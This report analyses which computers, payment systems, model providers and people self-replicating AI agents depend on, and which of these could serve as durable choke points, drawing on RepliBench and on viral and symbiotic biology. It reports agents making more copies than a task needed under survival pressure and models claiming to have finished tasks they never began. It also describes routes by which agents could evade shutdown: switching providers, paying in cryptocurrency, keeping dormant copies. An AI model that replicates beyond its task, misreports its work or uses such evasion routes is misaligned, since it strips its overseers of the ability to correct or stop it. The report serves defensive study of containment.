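# Choke points for self-replicating AI agents: what copies of an AI need from computers, payment systems and people

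## What a self-replicating AI agent needs in order to copy itself

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other computers without a person directing each step. Government testers and AI companies have measured parts of this ability since 2023, because a system that copies itself faster than people can remove the copies would be hard to shut down. Earlier versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability that requires special safeguards, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

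Every copy of a self-replicating AI agent needs a model and a computer to run it on, and usually money, accounts and some help from people. Similarly, a virus cannot reproduce without the machinery of the cell it infects, and many organisms cannot live without a partner species. Somebody supplies each thing the copy needs, and that supplier may be able to notice the copy or cut it off. How long a cut-off works depends on what the agent needs and where else it can get it.

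In this field, an agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it act over many steps, for example by running programs or using websites. The model consists of weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and such a model is called "open-weight". Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model over the internet. A host is any machine, account or person whose resources a copy uses to run or spread.

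Researchers define self-replication in different ways. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to copy its weights, application code and software environment onto other machines without human supervision. Taken literally, this excludes any agent that rents its model from a company. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes models that create new copies without an explicit prompt to do so, which makes it relevant who started the process. A broader definition works better for studying what agents depend on, under which an agent replicates when it gets another working copy of itself running, regardless of which parts are copied or who started the process.

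A copy of an AI agent counts as established only if it can keep running and can copy itself again. Files on a disk do nothing until a model runs them, and a copy that runs only until its first unpaid bill and leaves no successor does not sustain replication. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark by Justin Chavarria and colleagues, grades copying and persistence on separate scales because the easier kinds of copying are of little use for sustained replication. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reserves the term "rogue replication" for a self-sustaining population that outlives the task its first members had. On this view, recurring needs deserve the most attention. An agent may have to obtain its weights only once, but it needs electricity, computing time and often a paid-up account every day, and each day gives the supplier another chance to notice the agent.

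### Three kinds of replicator

A weight-copying agent transfers its model's weights to each new machine and runs them there. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte and needs specialised hardware to run. Unless the model is open-weight, the agent must first get the weights past the security of the company that owns it. Once running, the agent doesn't depend on a model provider, so no provider can switch it off. As small models improve, the hardware requirement shrinks. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) judge that small models may be months away from copying themselves across cheap household devices.

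A file-copying agent copies only the small files that define it and calls a model that someone else runs. The fullest account of this threat is *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax, who had in mind OpenClaw agents. OpenClaw is an open-source agent framework that became very popular in early 2026. Each OpenClaw agent has its own set of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, which hold its personality and standing instructions. Anyone can download the rest of the software for free. Eggsyntax estimates that even with a generous allowance for history and notes, the files are at most about a millionth of the size of a large model's weights and would take roughly a second to upload.

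In eggsyntax's harmless example, a user tells her agent to make a copy of itself with a hosting company. The agent uses her account to rent a server, installs the framework, copies its files and starts the new instance while she sleeps. Two agents with the same personality are now running. None of these steps requires the agent to steal a model or break into a computer. The worrying versions differ only in that nobody is in charge any more, or that the agents run scams or use a lot of other people's computing power.

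The remaining kind, the persona, is barely software. It is a character that a chatbot takes on in conversation, and some personas spread because people pass on the text that brings them out. eggsyntax mentions these "spiral personas" mainly to exclude them, since they cannot spread without people. They belong in this comparison because they depend on human hosts more than any other kind does.

| What a copy needs | Weight-copying agent | File-copying agent | Persona passed on by people |
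|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Its own weights, on every machine | A model that a provider runs | Whatever chatbot the person uses |
| Machine | One with enough memory and computing power for the model | An ordinary small server | None of its own |
| Money | Rent for hardware, unless it takes over someone else's | Charges for model use, and often a server bill | None; the person or the chatbot company pays |
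| Accounts | With a cloud company, if it rents | With a hosting company and a model provider | The person's own |
| Human help | Useful | Useful | Indispensable for every copy |

When Boxuan Zhang and colleagues tested replication at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, they gave each agent with an open model four data-centre graphics processors, while agents that called a company's model over the internet had eight ordinary processor cores and no graphics processor.

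A file-copying agent is lighter but depends on more outside parties. eggsyntax lists the points where someone could stop such an agent and finds a way around most of them. A hosting company can shut down the server if somebody has found it, but a quiet agent looks to the host like any other web application that calls a language model. Model providers can refuse to serve the agent, but it can switch to another provider or model. Card companies can block a card fairly easily, but an agent that holds cryptocurrency may be able to change tokens faster than anyone can shut them down. Defenders can also exploit security flaws in the agent framework until its developers fix them. Overall, eggsyntax judges that shutdown would range from simple to very difficult, and would be hardest for an agent with an open model on a hosting network that no single company controls.

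This is a forecast, and eggsyntax acknowledges that people knew little at the time about how reliable OpenClaw agents were over long tasks. The expected harm is smaller than with agents that copy their weights, and closer to that of computer viruses than to a catastrophe. The forecast is plausible because an agent needs only to copy 50 kilobytes and rent a server, which was already well within the abilities of early 2026 models. eggsyntax adds that once copies begin to spread, those whose files happen to help them survive will become more common, so acting early should be easier than acting late.

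An agent can also move from one kind to another. A file-copying agent whose provider cuts it off could rent a stronger machine and run an open-weight model there. It would then need better hardware instead of a model provider. Replacing one need with another in this way, called substitution, is the main reason blocking a single need may achieve little.

### RepliBench: dividing the task into parts

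The most systematic attempt to list what replication requires is *RepliBench*, a benchmark the AI Security Institute published in April 2025. It adapts fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts from an event and repeatedly breaks it down into what would have to happen for it to occur. The institute broke replication down until the steps were small enough to test, and ended with 20 families of tasks under four headings.

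*Obtaining weights* means getting a copy of the model out of a controlled environment, past defences of varying strength. *Replicating onto compute* (computing power) means getting a working copy running on a new system. One test measures whether an agent can set up a copy across a network of machines, and whether that copy can then do the same, which an established copy would need to do on a larger scale. *Obtaining resources* covers getting money and rented computing power, including accounts with the companies that supply them. *Persistence* means holding on to the new machines and staying out of human control for extended periods.

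A file-copying agent doesn't need anything listed under the first heading. RepliBench included this case under the label "API only" (an API is the interface through which a program calls a model run elsewhere). eggsyntax later credited the benchmark with describing the threat first.

The institute tested seven leading models on the tasks in isolated environments, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors. The best model was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. Models did well at tasks with a well-defined interface, such as renting a server of the right size or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. None passed a simple know-your-customer check, which companies use to verify a customer's identity, and the models struggled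 to get past realistic defences around model weights and to set up copies that would last.

Those results are now out of date. The institute noted that image generators had improved since the test, and it expected scores on the identity check to rise substantially. The check stopped the models of early 2025 because they drew poor identity cards, and barriers of this kind stop working once models gain the missing skill.

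The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the AI Security Institute released in December 2025, contains the most recent published scores. They date from that summer and cover 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The pattern across the stages had changed little. Models were good at obtaining money and computing power but still weak at replicating onto new machines and keeping access to them.

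These figures can overstate or understate an agent's ability to replicate. The tasks are simplified, and real replication requires an agent to complete several of them in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four about 13% of the time. An agent that can retry after a failure would do better, if the failure does not give it away. The institute's own *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) warns that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in the real world. However, some models in the original tests claimed to have finished tasks they had never begun, or skipped parts that looked ethically doubtful, so a low score does not always reflect a lack of ability.

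The RepliBench scores are also more than a year old and no longer a current measure of what models can do. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models could replicate themselves from beginning to end in simplified tests, while models with 30 billion weights or fewer managed many single steps but made mistakes when combining them. RepliBench is therefore most useful today as a list of what an agent needs to replicate.

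### Four levels of independence

RepliBench treats these needs side by side, while Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put them in order and ask who could still stop the agent at each stage. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can sustain itself by acquiring and allocating resources, and can plan and act through digital interfaces, without continuing human participation. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, pays its own costs, adapts its methods to its surroundings, and can move or copy itself between infrastructures so that no single party can easily shut it down.

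At level 1, the agent is a capable tool. A human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can end the operation by stopping the program or withdrawing the credentials.

An agent reaches level 2 when it controls its own funds and its expected income at least covers its running costs. Losing its sponsor would no longer stop it. But it still depends on one particular host, or on one account available only to a customer with a verified identity. Qu and colleagues call this dependence the level's choke point. Whoever controls the host can turn the agent off, however much money it has.

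At level 3, the agent removes this weakness by copying itself. It can rent new machines, transfer its keys, memory and instructions to them, and resume work there without human help. The lineage of copies can survive the loss of any one machine, as long as new copies appear faster than defenders remove old ones. At level 4, the agents can also revise their own tools, strategies and code, test the changes and undo those that fail, so they can keep operating when platforms change their rules or take countermeasures.

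Qu and colleagues said in April 2026 that no fully self-sovereign agent existed, because agents were unreliable over long tasks and had difficulty earning a steady surplus. They still regard such agents as a near-term possibility.

The ladder helps show what a given defence would hold back, but agents need not climb it in order. eggsyntax's example agent copies itself on its user's account before it has earned anything, and an agent that takes over other people's machines might never need money. At level 3, an agent no longer depends on any particular host, but each new copy still needs somebody to provide a machine and, unless the agent carries its own weights, somebody to provide a model. If five companies supplied every suitable machine and shared what they knew, the choke point of level 2 would reappear one step higher up. Whether suppliers could form this choke point in practice depends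 on how many there are and how easily they can recognise a self-replicating agent.

### Ability and tendency

Everything so far concerns what an agent could do, but tests of ability don't show whether it would try. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built an experiment to separate the two questions.

Zhang and colleagues placed agents in a test cluster run with Kubernetes, software that companies use to manage many copies of a program across a group of machines. Each agent was part of a service that answered incoming requests and had permission to operate the cluster. In one scenario, the load rose and the agent had to bring it back to a healthy level. Nobody mentioned copying, but starting more copies of the service was the natural solution. The researchers ran ten trials per model and recorded how often the agent made any copy and how often it made more than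 the task required.

Claude Sonnet 4, from Anthropic, and Qwen-2.5-72b, an open-weight model from Alibaba, each copied itself and solved the problem in all ten trials. A test of ability would rank them equal, but Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 copies, two per trial, and never made more than it needed, while Qwen made 66 and exceeded the number needed in every trial.

In a harsher scenario, an automated process kept shrinking a service that the agent had been told to keep available. The lasting solution was to start a new, separate deployment that the process would not touch. Claude Sonnet 4 made excess copies in 90% of trials. Qwen's rate of excess fell to zero, but a command log that Liu and colleagues published for the same scenario shows Qwen repeatedly asking for nine copies inside the deployment that was being shrunk. The zero is probably due more to how the experimenters counted than to any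 restraint by Qwen.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that pressure on an agent's survival can override its safety training. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the tendency to self-replicate varies with the situation. The agents' instructions made continuous service their primary mission, so extra copies were a means to an assigned end, and a human engineer worried about an outage might well have started too many as well. In a variant of the first scenario, the experimenters forbade the agents to use cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then copied itself in 20% of trials instead of 90%. Adding a threat of shutdown raised the figure to 30%, a difference of one trial in ten. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and all the copies stayed inside a cluster that the experimenters had provided and paid for, so none of the agents had to find a machine or open an account. The agents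 that used company-run models copied only the program that calls the model, which makes them file-copying agents in the terms used above.

As of December 2025, the AI Security Institute had seen no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. Models have tried to do so in controlled evaluations, some of which researchers designed to bring out the behaviour.

How much a model's own tendency to replicate matters depends on who starts the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* distinguishes agents that people release on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative, and describes the latter as facing additional barriers. A person who releases a replicator instructs it to copy itself, and can also supply the first server, the first payment and a verified account. A well-behaved model offers some protection against unprompted replication,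 but much less against someone who takes an open-weight model and removes its safeguards. Both kinds of agent must keep meeting the same needs after the initial supplies run out, so controlling how they meet those needs could work even when nobody can vouch for the model's behaviour.

### Choke points and durability

A dependency is anything an agent must get from outside itself to keep running or to make another copy. It becomes a choke point when so few parties control it that they can use it to detect or stop copies. Every agent needs electricity, but electricity is a poor choke point because a power company cannot tell an agent's consumption from anyone else's. A model provider is a better candidate because every request from a file-copying agent passes through the provider's servers.

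A choke point is durable if it still works after the agents, or the people behind them, have adapted to it. For example, a model provider might learn to recognise a family of agents and block them. The block is a real choke point, but it is not durable if the agents move to another provider the same afternoon. It may last for years if every adequate substitute is scarce, expensive or monitored just as closely.

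A control can let some copies of an agent through and still make the population shrink, as long as each copy leaves, on average, fewer than one successor before somebody removes it. Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments can affect how common self-sovereign agents become but cannot rule out their existence, because agents can spread across providers and jurisdictions. That may well be right, but it does not rule out containing them in this way.

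## How viruses depend on host cells, and why some treatments aimed at the host last

Viruses get nearly everything they need to multiply from the cells they infect. Drug developers have tried to treat infections by cutting off some of these supplies, and have followed thousands of patients to see how the virus responded. Some treatments still worked after years, while others stopped working in some patients within months. Knowing why helps in judging choke points on self-replicating agents, although agents can adapt in ways that no virus can.

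### What the cell supplies

A virus particle is little more than genetic material (DNA or RNA) in a protein shell, sometimes with a fatty outer envelope. *Host Cell Virus Interactions*, a review from January 2026, describes how viruses rely on the cell at every step of their replication cycle.

Infection begins when proteins on the virus particle's surface attach to a receptor, a protein on the outside of the cell that normally does another job, such as receiving signals from the immune system. Inside the cell, the particle's shell comes apart and releases the genetic material, a step called uncoating (Wang, Thitithanyanont and Wang, 2022, *Synthesis, Assembly and Processing of Viral Proteins*). Many viruses have genes for the enzyme that then copies this material, but the cell supplies the chemical building blocks and the energy. The cell's ribosomes, which build proteins, then read the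 viral genes and make viral proteins. These proteins and the new genomes assemble into particles, often with help from the cell's own proteins and membranes. The particles leave by bursting the cell or by budding through its outer membrane, and those that bud take a piece of the membrane as their envelope.

Viruses depend more completely on ribosomes than on any of these other supplies. Some large viruses have genes for parts of the protein-making machinery, but nobody has found a virus that can make proteins on its own, according to Krupovic and Koonin (2026), in *The selfish ribosome*. They attribute this to the energy and time a virus would need to build its own ribosomes before it could build anything else. A bacterial ribosome contains about 50 proteins as well as long RNA molecules, and takes about seven minutes to make. A growing *E. coli* bacterium has at least 20,000 of them, and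 making ribosomes would use most of a virus's energy. Many viruses can multiply in a test tube without intact cells if researchers supply the protein-making machinery and the raw materials.

A drug that shut down ribosomes would stop the virus by killing the patient's cells, which make all their own proteins on the same ribosomes. Ribosomes also don't distinguish between viral and cellular instructions. *Ribosomal control in RNA virus-infected cells* describes how some viruses have RNA structures that recruit ribosomes without the chemical cap that cells normally put on their own messages.

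### How much a treatment has to block

A treatment doesn't need to stop every infection of a new cell. Juhász, Bartha and colleagues (2024), in *Probability of early infection extinction depends linearly on the virus clearance rate*, set out the standard model of an infection inside one body, which shows how much is enough:

dT/dt = −βTV

dI/dt = βTV − δI

dV/dt = pI − cV

T is the number of target cells, which are uninfected cells that the virus can infect. I is the number of infected cells, V is the number of free virus particles, and t is time. The left side of each line is the rate at which one of these three numbers changes. β (beta) measures how readily a particle infects a target cell, δ (delta) is the rate at which infected cells die, p is the rate at which each infected cell produces particles, and c is the rate at which the body clears particles. The model leaves out the production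 of new target cells, which is reasonable for a short infection.

Suppose that one cell is infected and that T0 target cells surround it. The infected cell lives for 1/δ on average, so it releases p/δ particles. Each particle lasts for 1/c on average and infects βT0/c cells in that time. Multiplying the two gives the basic reproduction number, which is the average number of new cells that one infected cell goes on to infect at the start:

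R0 = βpT0/(cδ)

The infection tends to grow if R0 is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. A drug that blocks a fraction e of entries into new cells reduces the number to (1 − e)R0. To bring this below 1, e must exceed 1 − 1/R0.

*Insight into treatment of HIV infection from viral dynamics models* (Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2018) reports estimates of R0 for HIV that range from 2 to 25, with a median of about 8. To stop the infection from growing, a treatment must block more than 87.5% of viral entries into cells if R0 is 8, more than 50% if it is 2, and more than 96% if it is 25. With an R0 of 8, a drug that blocked 80% of entries would still leave each infected cell infecting an average of 1.6 others.

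Combining drugs makes the threshold much easier to reach. *Mathematical Analysis of Viral Replication Dynamics and Antiviral Treatment Strategies* gives the combined effect of a drug that blocks infection and one that reduces particle production. If each is 70% effective, either one alone would lower an R0 of 8 only to 2.4. Together they let through 30% of 30%, or 9%, which lowers R0 to 0.72. This calculation assumes that a virus that gets past one drug is no better than others at getting past the second.

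Chance also matters while an infection is small. Juhász and colleagues simulated infections in a sheet of 40,000 lung cells, each starting from a single infected cell, with 1,000 runs for each clearance rate. The share of infections that died out by chance was close to 1/R0, which would be roughly one in eight at an R0 of 8. For most clearance rates, infections almost never died out by chance once five to ten cells were infected.

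The threshold also does not apply to virus that is not multiplying. HIV inserts its genes into some long-lived immune cells, where they can lie dormant through decades of treatment. Hill and colleagues explain that this is why the infection returns when patients stop treatment, even if the drugs had held R0 below 1 for years.

### Aiming at the virus or at the cell

Most antiviral drugs act on a protein that the virus makes, and viruses can change their own proteins. HIV gains about one new mutation for every three cells it infects, and Hill and colleagues estimate from a model that it infects around a billion cells a day in an untreated patient. At those rates, every possible single-letter change to HIV's genome arises thousands of times a day. If one of those changes makes the virus resistant to a drug, resistant viruses will soon replace the ones the drug can stop.

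Other viruses have also become resistant to drugs. *Host cell entry receptors as pharmacological targets in respiratory viral infections*, a review from August 2026, describes how a single change in one influenza protein caused widespread resistance to the drug oseltamivir without reducing the virus's ability to spread. Researchers who grew the COVID-19 virus with nirmatrelvir, one of the newest drugs against it, also obtained resistant strains.

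Host-directed drugs act on parts of the patient's cells that the virus uses. The virus cannot mutate a human gene, so the drug's target stays the same. *Extending the Targets for Coronavirus Antivirals Beyond That of Approved Drugs* (2026) concludes that resistance to such drugs is unlikely, but that the drugs are much more likely to be toxic. *Lipids, Tetraspanins, and Exosomes* (2025) is more cautious about resistance, since viruses may switch to another cell pathway or change how they interact with the one the drug blocks, and HIV has done both.

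### HIV and the CCR5 receptor

To enter a cell, HIV first attaches to a protein called CD4 and then to a second receptor, usually CCR5. The drug maraviroc binds to CCR5 and changes its shape so that the virus can no longer use it.

People can live without CCR5. About 1% of people of European descent inherit two broken copies of its gene. *CCR5 as a Therapeutic Target in HIV Disease* (Iqbal, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) describes them as almost completely resistant to HIV strains that use this receptor. But they are more vulnerable to brain infection by West Nile virus, and studies disagree on whether they are more likely to die of influenza.

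Two large trials, MOTIVATE 1 and 2, tested maraviroc in people who had already taken several kinds of HIV drug or had resistant virus. Everyone received the best available combination of other drugs, plus either maraviroc or a placebo. Iqbal and colleagues report that after 48 weeks, 46% of those on maraviroc had almost no detectable virus, compared with 17% of those on placebo.

Jubb, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Incidence of CXCR4 tropism and CCR5-tropic resistance in treatment-experienced participants receiving maraviroc*, examined why the treatment failed in other patients. Of 574 people on maraviroc whose outcome was known, 75 had virus that could enter cells through another receptor, CXCR4, when treatment failed, compared with only 7 of 178 patients on placebo. Another 87 people on maraviroc had virus that still used CCR5 when treatment failed, and in 26 of them the virus could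 now use the receptor with the drug attached. Raising the dose does not help against this kind of resistance, because the virus can enter even when every receptor has maraviroc on it.

In 53 of the 87 patients whose virus still used CCR5, the virus remained fully sensitive to maraviroc. Jubb and colleagues could check for missed doses in 29 such patients and found signs of them in 15. The virus in these patients may not have adapted at all, since missed doses probably left CCR5 unblocked some of the time.

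In most patients, the virus that used CXCR4 was already present before treatment. *Clonal analysis of HIV-1 genotype and function associated with virologic failure* (Lewis, Mori and colleagues, 2018) compared the genes of virus taken from 20 patients, 16 of them on maraviroc, before and during treatment. In all 20, the CXCR4 virus belonged to a different lineage from the main CCR5 population, and in 14 its relatives were found in the pre-treatment sample. Maraviroc had suppressed the CCR5 majority, leaving the small CXCR4 minority to grow. Among eight patients followed after stopping the drug, the CCR5 virus became dominant again in seven.

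The trials had tried to exclude anyone with such a minority, but the test used at the time missed small ones. Jubb and colleagues later used a more sensitive test to exclude more of these patients. Failures with CXCR4-using virus then fell from 91 of 493 patients to 48 of 392, so even the better test didn't find every substitute.

Strong companion drugs helped more. Treatment failed with virus that used CXCR4 in 19% of patients whose other drugs were weakest, compared with 3% of those whose other drugs were strongest. No patient in the strongest group had treatment fail with virus that could use drug-bound CCR5. This would be expected, since a variant that escapes maraviroc still has to escape the other drugs.

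Blocking CXCR4 as well might solve the problem, but it is riskier because the body needs that receptor much more. Blood stem cells rely on it to reach the bone marrow and stay there. Iqbal and colleagues conclude that gene editing could remove CXCR4 from mature immune cells but not safely from stem cells.

### Hepatitis C and cyclophilin

Hepatitis C had more difficulty adapting to the loss of a host protein. The virus uses cyclophilin A, which helps other proteins change shape, and the drug alisporivir blocks it. In *DEB025 (Alisporivir) Inhibits Hepatitis C Virus Replication*, Coelmont, Hanoulle and colleagues (2010) grew cells containing self-copying parts of the viral genome and slowly raised the dose of alisporivir. Resistance took about 20 weeks to appear, compared with less than two weeks for typical drugs aimed at the virus's own enzymes. Only one mutation was common to all four runs,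 and by itself it reduced the virus's sensitivity to the drug just 3.9-fold.

The resistant virus still needed cyclophilin A, but less of it than the original did. It copied itself about eight times as well as the original in cells with very little cyclophilin A, but about six times worse in ordinary cells. The adaptation would therefore be a disadvantage wherever the drug was absent.

Results in patients were similar. In *Multiple Mutations in Domain II of NS5A*, Pawlotsky (2013) reported that the virus rebounded during treatment in 7 of 260 patients on regimens that began without interferon, an older hepatitis drug. Five of the seven had low levels of alisporivir in their blood. Combining several mutations made the virus less sensitive to alisporivir, but generally made it copy itself less well.

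In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration put trials of alisporivir on hold over safety concerns after six of about 1,800 people who had taken the drug developed inflammation of the pancreas and one died, according to aidsmap's *Hepatitis C drug alisporivir is effective, but pancreatitis a concern* (2012). All six had also taken interferon, which can itself cause the condition in rare cases.

*Randomised clinical trial* (Zeuzem, Flisiak and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of 1,081 patients that the hold cut short. Adding alisporivir to the standard drugs raised the cure rate from 53% to 69%. Inflammation of the pancreas was about as common without alisporivir (0.8%) as with it (0.6%), so the trial gives little reason to blame the drug for it. However, anaemia, low platelet counts and high blood pressure were more common in patients who took alisporivir.

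Meanwhile, combinations of drugs aimed at viral proteins improved, and they now cure more than 95% of hepatitis C patients in 8 to 12 weeks, according to *The combination of the NS5A and cyclophilin inhibitors*. The virus can resist each of these drugs alone more easily than it can resist alisporivir, but together they can clear the infection before resistance matters. This is possible because hepatitis C, unlike HIV, leaves no dormant reservoir. A control can therefore be enough even if its target would eventually adapt to it, as long as it eliminates the target first.

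### Three tests of a durable target

These cases suggest three tests for a target in the host. The virus must need it, the virus must have no substitute for it, and the host must be able to tolerate its loss.

Bulevirtide, a drug against hepatitis D, comes closest to passing all three. It blocks NTCP, a protein that liver cells use to take up bile acids and that the hepatitis B and D viruses use to enter those cells. European regulators approved it in 2020, according to *Updates on Recent Advancements in Hepatitis D Virus Treatment*. Hollnberger, Liu and colleagues found no resistance in trial patients, even though some had responded poorly (*No virologic resistance to bulevirtide monotherapy detected in patients through 24 weeks*). Applied Clinical Trials (2025) reported no sign of resistance after 96 weeks in a later-stage trial.

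The body tolerates the loss of NTCP fairly well. Bile acids in the blood often rise, but *Bulevirtide Monotherapy Is Safe and Well Tolerated in Chronic Hepatitis Delta*, which pooled three trials with 269 patients, found no serious side effects caused by the drug. However, *144 Weeks of bulevirtide monotherapy for chronic hepatitis D* found that fewer patients showed a response after treatment ended, so the block may have to stay in place to keep working.

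| Host target | Can the virus do without it? | Can the virus use a substitute? | Can the host bear its loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosomes (all known viruses) | No | No | No |
| CCR5 (HIV) | Only with another receptor | Yes, CXCR4 | Mostly |
| Cyclophilin A (hepatitis C) | Partly, after costly mutations | None found in these studies | Uncertain; some side effects |
| NTCP (hepatitis D) | No sign of it in 96 weeks | No sign of it in 96 weeks | Mostly; bile acids rise |

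### From viruses to agents

An agent that copies itself goes through steps that roughly match those of a virus.

| Viral step | Rough equivalent for an agent | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Getting access to a machine or account | A hosting company, or the owner of a hijacked machine |
| Uncoating | Unpacking and starting the software | The machine's operating system |
| Copying | Duplicating the agent's files or weights | Storage and network capacity |
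| Protein-making | Running the model | A model provider, or the machine's own processors |
| Assembly | Joining model, files and accounts into a working copy | Several suppliers at once |
| Exit | Starting a successor somewhere else | A network connection and another host |

The comparison with viruses fits best for a file-copying agent, which depends on somebody else's model much as viral genes depend on the host's ribosomes. A weight-copying agent resembles a virus that brings its own ribosomes, which evolution has apparently never produced. Ribosomes have been too great a burden for viruses to carry for billions of years, but agents have less to carry whenever a smaller model becomes good enough. A family of agents could therefore depend completely on a model provider today and no longer need one within a year or two.

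Access to a model is also easier to block selectively than ribosomes are, which helps defenders. No drug can switch off ribosomes for the virus alone, but a model provider can close one account and keep serving everyone else. This does the host little harm if the provider has picked the right account. A rule so broad that it cuts off many ordinary customers is the equivalent of a toxic drug, and a provider under commercial pressure would probably not keep it for long.

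The analogy between viruses and AI agents is weakest in how they adapt. HIV got around maraviroc either because a suitable variant already existed or because a random mutation happened to work. An agent can plan, and might open an account with a second provider before the first one blocks it. It can also buy a substitute for what it has lost, which a virus cannot do. And it can change within a single generation, by switching models or rewriting its instructions while it runs. The 20 weeks that hepatitis C needed to adapt to alisporivir therefore can't be used to estimate how long a block on an agent would last.

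A high refusal rate is not enough to stop agents that can keep applying for hosting. If seven out of eight hosting companies refused an agent, this would match the 87.5% blocking threshold for an R0 of 8. But a refused agent can apply to the next company, whereas a virus doesn't make extra particles because earlier ones failed. If each application had an independent one-in-eight chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed about 74% of the time.

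The comparison with viruses holds better for the drawbacks of adapting. An agent that switches from a strong model to a weaker one may survive, as the resistant hepatitis C virus did, but earn less and make more mistakes. Dormant copies are a problem with both viruses and agents, since files in a forgotten storage account could restart a population of agents after defenders relax a block. However, defenders can also plan. A company that recognises an agent can tell its competitors what to look for before the agent reaches them, whereas cells cannot signal one another in advance about a particular strain of HIV.

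## How organisms depend on partners, and how partners limit cheating

A virus harms the cell it depends on, but many organisms depend on partners that gain from the relationship. Biologists call a relationship mutualism if both species benefit, commensalism if one benefits and the other is unaffected, and parasitism if one benefits at the other's expense. An AI agent's relationships with its hosts vary in the same way. A cloud company earns money from an agent that pays its bills, while the owner of a server the agent has broken into only loses.

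A plant uses energy to make nectar for bees but benefits overall because they pollinate it. *Definitions of parasitism, considering its potentially opposing effects at different levels* places relationships on a continuum according to the net harm or benefit to the host, and notes that a pair of species can move along it over time. Even partners that both benefit have conflicting interests, since each would do better by giving less and taking more. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled hosts and the microbes inside them that cannot live without each other. They found that conditions usually favour exploitation by the microbe, though the result is often a stalemate.

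### Obligate and facultative partners

A partnership is obligate for a species that cannot survive or reproduce without its partner, and facultative for a species that benefits from its partner but can survive and reproduce without it.

Yuccas, a group of mostly desert plants in North America, and the moths that pollinate them need each other to reproduce. Pellmyr (2003), in *Yuccas, Yucca Moths, and Coevolution*, describes how a female moth gathers pollen with tentacles on her mouthparts and carries it in a ball under her head. The ball can contain nearly 10,000 grains and make up almost a tenth of her weight. In most species she cuts into a flower's ovary, lays eggs there and then fertilises the flower by placing pollen on its stigma. Her larvae eat some of the seeds, and the rest can grow into new yuccas.

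In the nineteenth century, the entomologist Charles Riley tested whether other insects could replace yucca moths as pollinators. He enclosed yucca flowers in gauze bags with 25 honeybees for 72 hours, or with 36 soldier beetles for 24 hours, and no fruit developed. Flowers enclosed with yucca moths produced fruit. Riley also noted that yuccas newly planted in places without the moths never set fruit. The only known exception is *Yucca aloifolia*, which sometimes fruits without moths for unknown reasons.

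A species that loses an obligate partner may not die out quickly. Yuccas live for decades or centuries, so a population without its pollinating moths could survive for a long time without producing a seed. Similarly, an agent that loses its only source of money can keep running until its prepaid credit runs out.

*Lithophragma*, a small wildflower of western North America, has a facultative relationship with a relative of the yucca moths. The moth pollinates the flowers while laying eggs in them. It is more effective per visit than any other insect, but bee flies and solitary bees visit far more often. Pellmyr reports that over two years in Washington State, the moth accounted for only 0.8 to 2% of the seeds. These plants would lose little if the moth disappeared, but the moth depends heavily on *Lithophragma* because it lays its eggs nowhere else.

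An agent's relationship with a large cloud company is just as lopsided, because the agent needs a machine from somebody but losing one customer would hardly affect the company.

### How dependence deepens

Most aphids carry bacteria called *Buchnera* inside special cells. Aphids live on plant sap, which lacks some of the amino acids they need, and *Buchnera* makes these for them. Mothers pass the bacteria to their offspring, as they have for at least 150 million years.

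Over that time, *Buchnera* has lost most of its genes. *Comparative genomics of the primary endosymbiont Buchnera aphidicola in aphid hosts* (Liang, Dikow and colleagues, 2024) compared 72 *Buchnera* genomes, which ranged from about 412,000 to 646,000 letters of DNA. The gut bacterium *E. coli* has about 4.6 million. The 72 genomes contained 684 different genes, but only 256 were in every one.

A bacterium can lose a gene without much harm if its host already performs that gene's function. Bacteria sealed inside an aphid have little chance of picking up a working copy from elsewhere, so the loss tends to be permanent. *Buchnera*, one such bacterium, lacks the genes for making phospholipids, the main material of its membrane. According to *Reductive Evolution in Bacteria* (2001), it must import either the phospholipids or the enzymes that make them.

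The host becomes more dependent too. *The evolution of host-symbiont dependence* (Fisher, Henry and colleagues, 2017) compared 106 partnerships between hosts and bacteria. Hosts suffered most when they lost bacteria that provided nutrients and passed from parent to offspring. The more a host depended on its bacteria, the smaller the bacteria's genomes tended to be. *Extended genomes* calls such partnerships an "evolutionary rabbit hole", easier to enter than to leave. For example, damaged genes have made *Buchnera*'s proteins sensitive to heat, which may limit where its aphid hosts can live.

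Yet some aphids get nutrients they need from microbes other than *Buchnera*. In the cedar aphid *Cinara cedri*, *Buchnera* can no longer make the vitamin riboflavin or, by itself, the amino acid tryptophan. Lamelas, Gosalbes and colleagues (2011), in *Serratia symbiotica from the Aphid Cinara cedri*, found that *Buchnera* and a second bacterium, *Serratia symbiotica*, now make tryptophan together. *Serratia* is an optional partner in the pea aphid, but in the cedar aphid it has lost many genes and is close to being obligate. Another aphid has replaced *Buchnera* entirely with a yeast-like microbe, according to *Dynamics of Insect–Microbiome Interaction Influence Host and Microbial Symbiont*.

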